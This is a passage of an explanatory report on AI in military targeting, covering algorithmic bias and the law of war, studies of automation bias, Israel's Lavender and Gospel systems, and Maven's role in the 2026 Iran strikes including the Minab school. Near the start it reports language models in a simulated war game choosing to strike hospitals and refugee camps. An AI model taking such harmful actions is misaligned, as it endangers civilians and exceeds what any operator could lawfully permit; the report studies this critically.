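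*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) came closest to testing targeting decisions. In each of 90 simulated air conflicts, one of three language models controlled six unnamed nations for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. The crisis was the same each time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth.

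The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets (p = 0.763), but it made some difference to strikes on dual-use targets such as power stations and ports, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Gemini-2.5 attacked these 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. The choice of model mattered more than the region. With only ten runs per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias, but it offers little evidence that one exists. Drinkall also acknowledges that the long list of possible strikes may have encouraged the models to be aggressive.

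### When bias breaks the law

No treaty on the law of war mentions algorithmic bias. Whether a biased system leads to an unlawful attack depends mainly on what its users could have foreseen and what they did to check its output.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a target profile must be to satisfy the duty of distinction. Some of the experts SIPRI cites think the law requires an assessment of each person, which a profile based on age or phone use cannot provide. Others think armies have broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that even broad discretion does not permit an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable, systematic errors.

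The duty to take precautions is usually easier to apply, because carelessness may be enough to breach it. If an army has measured the southern district's 8% false-positive rate, its officers know that flags there need extra checking, and they break the law if they could feasibly check but don't. If the army never measured the rate, they may say that the bias surprised them, but that should be a weak excuse, because accepting it would reward armies for not testing. SIPRI argues that the duty of care covers planning and arguably design too, so an army could be at fault for failing to test.

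The better northern figures would not make strikes there lawful either, because only 31% of northern flags are correct and nobody could reasonably treat such a flag as sufficient verification. Bias makes the software less reliable in the south, but in both districts it is too unreliable to justify an attack by itself.

Bias can also distort judgements about proportionality. Suppose 30 civilians live near a command post, and a system that counts active phones reports 20. A commander might reasonably accept an attack that endangers 20 people but not one that endangers 30. The attack could be lawful if the commander had no reason to doubt the figure, because proportionality depends on the expected harm, not the eventual number of deaths. The attack would be much harder to defend if everyone knew that the area's poorest families had no phones.

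Recognising surrender is a further difficulty for autonomous weapons that attack people. At a SIPRI workshop, 15 experts discussed a hypothetical loitering munition that would hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several pointed out that people in some cultures surrender differently. The participants broadly agreed that armies could not lawfully use autonomous weapons against people if the weapons could not recognise local ways of surrendering.

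The law of war also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination by race, religion, sex or similar criteria. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power. Some governments and lawyers think it also applies to targeting, but the question is unsettled. If they are right, a system that consistently overlooked one minority could break this rule as well as the rule on proportionality.

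### How much can be removed?

Bias from missing data is the easiest to reduce. Developers can add examples of the people the system will encounter, and testers can report error rates separately for each group. The serious drawback, Bruun and Bo note, is that representative data on a population requires more surveillance of it. Collecting thousands of recordings of a minority's phone calls might make the software fairer to that minority, but it would also invade their privacy and could recreate the problem of the closely watched valley.

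Commanders can also set a higher threshold where the software performs badly. In the southern district, this might cut the false-positive rate from 8% to 2% but increase the number of fighters missed from 10 to 40 in every 100. An army may reasonably accept missing more fighters to protect civilians. Setting a threshold by district is relatively uncontroversial, but setting one by ethnicity would mean identifying each person's ethnicity and treating people differently because of it.

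Each personal trait multiplies the combinations that testers must cover, just as each battlefield condition does. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, three dialects and the presence or absence of a disability make 240 combinations. Testing with 200 known civilians for each would require 48,000 people, and testers would still miss groups that nobody thought to define. These limits on testing are one good reason to accept SIPRI's conclusion that nobody can remove all bias. Another is that fairness measures conflict when two towns have different numbers of fighters, and better data cannot make those numbers equal.

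Limits on use can prevent harm from a bias that nobody has found. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, whose shape does not depend on the crew's ethnicity or dress. This restriction works better than any correction to the data, but it rules out the uses where armies most want help identifying people.

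Decision-support systems will continue to produce names and addresses of possible targets in cities, so their users need evidence from other sources. SIPRI recommends several layers of checking. If the software flagged a man because of his phone contacts, a second program that analyses the same contacts would add almost no new evidence, but a local informant or a week of observation might reveal that he is the town's pharmacist. SIPRI also recommends training users to spot bias and employing cultural advisers during development, but asks whether such checks would overburden people who have to act quickly.

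### Is "bias" the right word?

Some critics think the term "bias" itself causes trouble, and it is vague. Choi and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 146 papers on language technology, which found that researchers often defined bias unclearly or inconsistently. When two governments promise to reduce bias, one may mean that its software should work equally well in every climate, and the other that its software should not endanger one ethnic group more than others. Governments could remove most of this confusion by stating which groups and error rates they mean.

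Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to the phrase "bias mitigation". International human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and in Kgomosotho's view a promise to mitigate it replaces an absolute duty with a weaker one. Kgomosotho compares the phrase to "signature strikes" and other terms that governments introduced after 2001 to fit new practices into existing law.

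The warning is fair, but eliminating discrimination does not require eliminating every statistical difference. No army can make all of a system's error rates equal when base rates differ between groups. The absolute duty makes most sense as a requirement to refuse any system that an army knows endangers one group without justification. Adding a training course and calling it "mitigation" would be a poor excuse for keeping such a system in service.

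A deeper objection is that an audit for bias can distract from whether the targeting policy is lawful. Auditors compare the software's flags with a list of correct answers, and the army usually writes that list. This matters especially for systems such as Israel's Lavender, which marked people rather than vehicles. Suppose an army's rule is that every man aged 16 to 60 in a zone counts as a fighter. Software could apply that rule with the same very low error rate for every ethnic group, and the auditors would find nothing wrong, even though they would be counting civilians, such as a 40-year-old baker, as correct identifications.

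## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Armies that use decision-support systems rely on a person to reject the software's wrong recommendations. That person may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts about it, or *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it deserves more trust than their own judgement.

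The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 accepted Patriot's mistaken label. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made roughly the reverse error when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, so they may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

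Automation bias also covers failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Someone who reviews only what the software flags will rarely catch what it missed, such as a family near a target.

### How much a review removes

In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 people, the software flagged 90 fighters and 495 civilians. Suppose a reviewer performs well, rejecting half of the wrong flags and keeping all the right ones. About 248 civilians remain on the list with the 90 fighters, so 73% of the people approved for attack are still civilians.

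The result depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. If the screen shows only the machine's summary, such as a man's score and his suspicious phone contacts, right and wrong flags will look much alike, because the software flagged those civilians for sharing features with fighters. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart may still reject many flags, but will remove the same share of fighters as of civilians. Now suppose the reviewer has evidence from a separate source, such as a week of observation, which supports the flag for 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians.

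| Review | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Rejects half of all flags at random | 45 | 248 | 85% |
| Rejects half of the wrong flags only | 90 | 248 | 73% |
| Uses one independent source | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| Requires two independent sources to agree | 73 | 5 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the two sources make unrelated mistakes. A high rejection rate does not prove that a review works, because the random reviewer rejects half the list and leaves the proportion of civilians unchanged.

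### Aircraft, cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most test rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described each source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

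People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. More skilled people also changed their answers less often after AI advice, at a rate of 18% for those who got every practice round right and more than 25% for those who got none right.

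Some people who changed their answer switched from a wrong one to a right one, so a change alone does not show automation bias. The estimate for experts also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured bias more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the times a participant switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from what they saw.

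Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When its advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, so the AI was right in about half of them, or 258. The researchers counted 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, even though they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to switch.

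It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the researchers think this probably helped but say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, however, a person's AI background did not predict bias. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and the public had answered three years earlier.

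A survey leaves out most of what makes combat difficult. Nobody died if a respondent was wrong, and respondents had no commander waiting or hundreds of cases left to review. They also had a guide for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and no comparable guide exists for telling a fighter from a civilian in a town. They gave their own answer before seeing the machine's advice, whereas an officer reviewing flags usually sees the machine's answer first. The gap between cadets and the public is therefore more informative than either group's error rate, which could be much higher in a real headquarters.

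### When people cannot check the advice

People defer far more when they have almost nothing to check the advice against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

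When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. When the robot agreed and people kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points, though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. They had committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so this precaution offers limited protection when the answer rests on a faint memory. The participants were not soldiers, and nobody told them how well they were doing, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing.

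Showing reviewers evidence can make them less likely to catch a machine's mistakes if the machine selects the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer and the medical sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer 23 times out of 25 when no citation seemed to support the model, and only 8 times out of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, but an intelligence officer would recognize the problem. A targeting system that displays the intercepted calls behind a flag also chooses which calls to display, and the officer may never see the calls that suggest an innocent explanation.

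### Hurry, effort and a good record

Time pressure has a less consistent effect than critics often assume. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The experts abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. Earlier research conflicts, and some studies found that people in a hurry rely on automation less. Time pressure also leaves a targeting officer no time to call for another source, an effect that none of these experiments measured.

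The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. If an officer can approve a strike with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the software's design encourages approval.

A machine that is usually right can also make its users less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

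Better software can be safer overall even if its users pay less attention. Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of them, leaving 5. If an improved version gets 1 of every 100 flags wrong and a complacent reviewer catches a tenth of those errors, an average of 0.9 errors per 100 flags remain. But the improvement comes almost entirely from the software, and an army could not count on this reviewer to catch the extra errors if the system moved to a new region and its error rate jumped.

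Soldiers may distrust a machine's advice when the stakes are high. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and objects that people often allege automation bias in targeting without evidence.

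This experiment is the closest to real targeting, and it is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But reluctance protects civilians most when officers reject the flags that are wrong. If officers became equally suspicious of every flag, they would approve fewer strikes, but the same share of the people they approved as targets would be civilians. Intelligence from people is not always more accurate, so preferring it could also lead to wrongful deaths. Suspicion of machines has sometimes been right, as when officers doubted false missile alarms during the Cold War.

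### Do training and better displays help?

General training in AI does not reliably protect reviewers from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Although they were free to ignore the advice, they scored 14 percentage points lower than the doctors who received it unaltered. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

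Skill at the task itself has helped reviewers somewhat more consistently. Experienced radiologists and pathologists relied less on the machine, and so did people who scored well in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds, although practice scores made no clear difference in the West Point analysis. This suggests that an army should teach reviewers to identify targets without software and keep them in practice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave difficult ethical judgements to software may gradually lose the ability to make them.

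Displays can also help reviewers catch mistakes. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave half of its 72 AI-trained doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. A military version would need accuracy figures for the place where the system is in use, and second opinions from software that fails in different cases.

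### Is the review a formality?

Critics warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*, published by the research institute IAPS, that the software narrows the options before a person sees them and that its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that filters out the alternatives and presents only a single "best" target for the commander to approve, so even a sceptical commander cannot weigh the other options.

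They also argue that such a review protects the institution more than the civilians. If a strike kills the wrong person, the officer who approved it is the obvious person to blame, even if the army gave that officer only a minute and a one-line summary to decide. But soldiers can also blame the software, and the Australian Army Research Centre reports the fear that those who can do so will take less care to prevent mistakes.

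The experiments do not support the strongest version of this criticism. Cadets usually resisted wrong advice when they could check it, Israeli personnel were wary of the machine, and a better display improved doctors' judgement. But in each case people had some basis for disagreeing and a real chance to do so. Whether a review is a formality therefore depends largely on decisions made by people senior to the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Patriot and Aegis, two very similar systems, supports this. The Army ran Patriot in automatic mode by default and trained its crews with rote drills, while the Navy had several sailors assess each radar track and warned them that parts of Aegis could fail. Although the Navy's approach did not save the airliner, the Army's had made Patriot, in the words of a researcher they quote, "de facto a fully automated system". When an army trains people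 to trust a machine too much, the commanders who chose that training bear most of the blame for their errors.

### What a reviewer needs

If each review took 20 minutes, checking the town's 585 flags would take 195 hours. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 targets a day, the capacity reported for Maven, would require more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. An army with fewer reviewers has to accept fewer targets or shorter reviews. Accounts conflict on how long Israeli officers spent on each name in Gaza.

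Reviewers also need information the software did not select, and they should see the case against a strike as well as the case for it. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then asked them how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 changed their answers, in nearly equal proportions for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. An officer who hears only one side may be following whichever argument the software presents. War on the Rocks proposes requiring systems to show rival explanations, alternative targets and uncertainty, even if this slows the decision.

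Other safeguards don't help if the reviewing officer cannot refuse a strike. Reviewers need the authority to do so without a superior's permission, and refusing should take no more paperwork than approving. A daily quota of targets would undermine that authority even if the rules guaranteed it.

Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, which is difficult if the army records everyone it kills as a fighter. Commanders could slip flags they know are false into the queue, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them, and count how many each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected 25 out of 50 would be doing about as well as the one who left 248 civilians on the list. Commanders can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know the software makes, so the test can't show whether reviewers would catch other kinds.

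## What happened when AI helped to pick targets in combat?

The first detailed public account of officers using software to choose whom to bomb concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the account comes from unnamed soldiers, and the Israeli military denies important parts of it. The evidence is stronger for an American strike on a girls' school in Iran in 2026, because outsiders can check leaks from the official inquiry against satellite images and missile fragments. Much less is public about drones in Ukraine and Libya that attack without a radio link.

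### Lavender and the Gospel

The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described two Israeli systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender recommends people. The Gospel is better documented, since the Israeli military wrote on its website in November 2023 that the system helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said in an interview that a targeting system produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, and that analysts had once found about 50 a year there.

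Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers on condition of anonymity. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. That number depended on the threshold score, which officers could lower when they wanted more targets.

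According to these officers, the army approved the system for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and aircraft often bombed the house at night with his family inside. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

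Reviewing all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 26 people. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take more than 12,000 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and checking whether the target was male would have removed hardly any of them.

The 10% figure is surprisingly low for software that searched a whole population. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrong flags would be only about one civilian in 600. A false-positive rate of 5%, as in the earlier example of a town, would have put more than 100,000 civilians on the list. A high threshold could explain the difference, but so could lenient checking of the sample. One of Abraham's sources said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. If the checkers used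 the same definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification.

Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the Israeli tools in September 2024. It used a public talk by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, to describe a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program a list of known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the program looks for people who resemble those on the list. The technique suits an army that knows some of its enemies but has no list of confirmed civilians. Its errors are hard to measure because nobody has established which of the unlabelled people are civilians. Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them could lead the army to break its duties of distinction and precaution.

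### What Israel denies, and what has emerged since

In reply to the April 2024 reports, the Israeli military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions of international law.

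Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk. In a video found by the Guardian, the officer explained how machine learning could start from a few known members of a group and find the rest, and said that the unit had used such a tool in 2021. The military may not say that a system "identifies" someone when it recommends a name and an officer later confirms it, which could explain most of the difference between the two accounts. But the accounts also conflict on how carefully officers confirmed the names, and nobody outside the military can settle that without its records.

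Later reporting supports the officers' account of the civilian tolls. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged changing its rules after that day's attack, but said its forces had continued to follow the law.

There is also some evidence about how errors arose. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in early 2025 that the system had attached a spreadsheet to several people's files. The spreadsheet was titled "finals" in Arabic and listed at least 1,000 students sitting an exam. The officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that the people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. This is one unnamed officer's account, but in it a reviewer caught a mistake because he could open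 the original document.

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so on these figures about 17% of the dead were named militants. The military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are correct, Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them. If a strike kills one correctly identified militant and 15 neighbours, fewer than 7% of the dead are militants, even though the software identified the target correctly.

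The death toll from this kind of bombing depends on how many people are on the target list and how many bystander deaths commanders will accept for each. People decide how many bystander deaths are acceptable, but software can make the list enormously longer. An army with the same rules but slower analysts would have had far fewer names on its list.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, which since late 2024 had included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. (Anthropic later lost this work in a dispute with the Pentagon.)

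*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders could ask for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by importance. The system suggested which unit should attack and with what weapon. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems.

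US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for a total of 13,500 strikes and adds that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that a planner used its map.

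Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes its job as scanning and summarising documents. These accounts are compatible if most of the suggestions came from existing records. For example, if a planner asks for the most important naval sites in southern Iran, the software may suggest targets by ranking only sites that analysts entered into the database years earlier.

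It is unclear how much the speed achieved. Axios's sources said the head of US Central Command told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives the most detailed account. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most aged 7 to 12. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to pick them up. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by. Other accounts mention two missiles, or at least one.

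Estimates of the death toll range from about 156 to at least 175. Iranian officials gave the highest figure in March, although state media later reported 168. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment that it updated in October. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. This matches the findings of a UN fact-finding mission, which attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes. Of these, 22 were at a sports hall in the city of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at the school. Independent checking has been difficult because foreign media need Iran's permission to report from the site, and AFP reported in *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) that its journalists could not reach it.

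The school shared a block with buildings of the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of their base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also appeared on Google Maps and had a website, which The Business Standard covered in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

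American records did not change. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported within two weeks that the building was a listed target. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as military, and Central Command officers used that label to create the coordinates for the strike. The agency had focused more on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than on Iran's navy.

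In 2019, one analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

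### Was the software to blame?

Officials initially thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They told The New York Times in March that it was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime. A similar mistake happened long before Maven existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to propose a target it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

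Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, argued that more AI might have saved the school. They believed the compound was a "deliberate target", a fixed site that analysts had listed well before the war, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A program that compared old and new satellite images would probably have detected the new walls. But staff normally request that comparison only after a human reviewer sees something odd, and a reviewer looking at one image with an old label had little reason to suspect a change.

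A less favourable account appeared in September, when Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the interviews. The officials said that staff entered the school into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some users at Central Command relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old records or contradictory intelligence. They also blamed the poor intelligence and the outdated images.

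Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both sides may be right about the facts, because Maven could have worked as its engineers intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. This is a form of automation bias, since the lack of a warning reassured them. It also resembles the Belgrade case, though the planners in 1999 had placed their misguided trust in an agency rather than a program.

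Sources disagree about whether Maven could have given a warning. Marta Bo, a legal researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), said that such platforms can flag how recent their data is and prompt users to verify it. If so, somebody failed to configure the system properly. But a person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that after the strike the company added features for finding inconsistencies, and that these had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the most useful check did not exist in February.

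Such a check would have taken little time. If it had flagged 5% of the first day's 1,000 targets as possibly out of date, spending 20 minutes on each of those 50 targets would have taken about 17 hours of work, which a small team could finish in an afternoon. Albergotti's sources therefore have a good case that software could help to prevent this kind of mistake, provided it can search the relevant records and someone acts on its warnings.

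Critics reply that the speed of the campaign left no time to check. Bloomberg's sources said the pace had reduced the time for confirming targets, and witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Even if only 0.5% of entries were out of date in this way, about 65 of the campaign's 13,000 targets would be mistakes.

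But haste cannot be the whole explanation. The analyst's note was more than six years old, and nobody had corrected the database since. The United States and Israel also chose when the war began, so planners of the opening strikes were not reacting to an Iranian attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

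The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such strikes. It had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a plan published in 2022, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Torpey reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and that none of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

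Crootof concludes that the targeting process failed and that blaming AI would be a mistake. She is right that a wrong label would have been dangerous with any software, or none. But Maven may have passed on an old error and made it look more reliable, a possibility that Just Security raises and her argument does not rule out. An officer who sees an entry in an ageing database might ask when somebody last checked it, but is less likely to ask when the same entry appears as a recommendation in a modern program that seems comprehensive.

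### Where the inquiries stand

By March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to people briefed on it. President Trump had blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawk missiles, and then said he would accept the results. The Pentagon has never published them, and lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the military had put off a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

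Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. By June, the government had gone no further in public than saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base, Airwars notes. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

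On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the failure to check the target went "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

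The mission based its finding on recklessness, meaning that those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting civilians and went ahead. Before the mission reported, Just Security doubted that anyone could be convicted of a war crime at the International Criminal Court if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school, because the court's rules generally require intent and knowledge. Just Security thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic, because it requires only negligence. That charge would still need a particular person who failed in a duty to update or check the record, and the errors at Minab involved at least two agencies and many officers over several years.

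### Drones that finish the attack alone in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a person usually chooses the target and software completes the attack. Small attack drones often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres because they are jammed or drop behind trees. If the drone has an add-on module, the pilot can draw a box around a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Without needing to classify the object, the software stores the pattern of pixels inside the box, looks for the closest match in each new video frame, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre.

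Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. These figures come from people who build and use the drones. They measure hits on the chosen target, not how often drones using the software struck something else.

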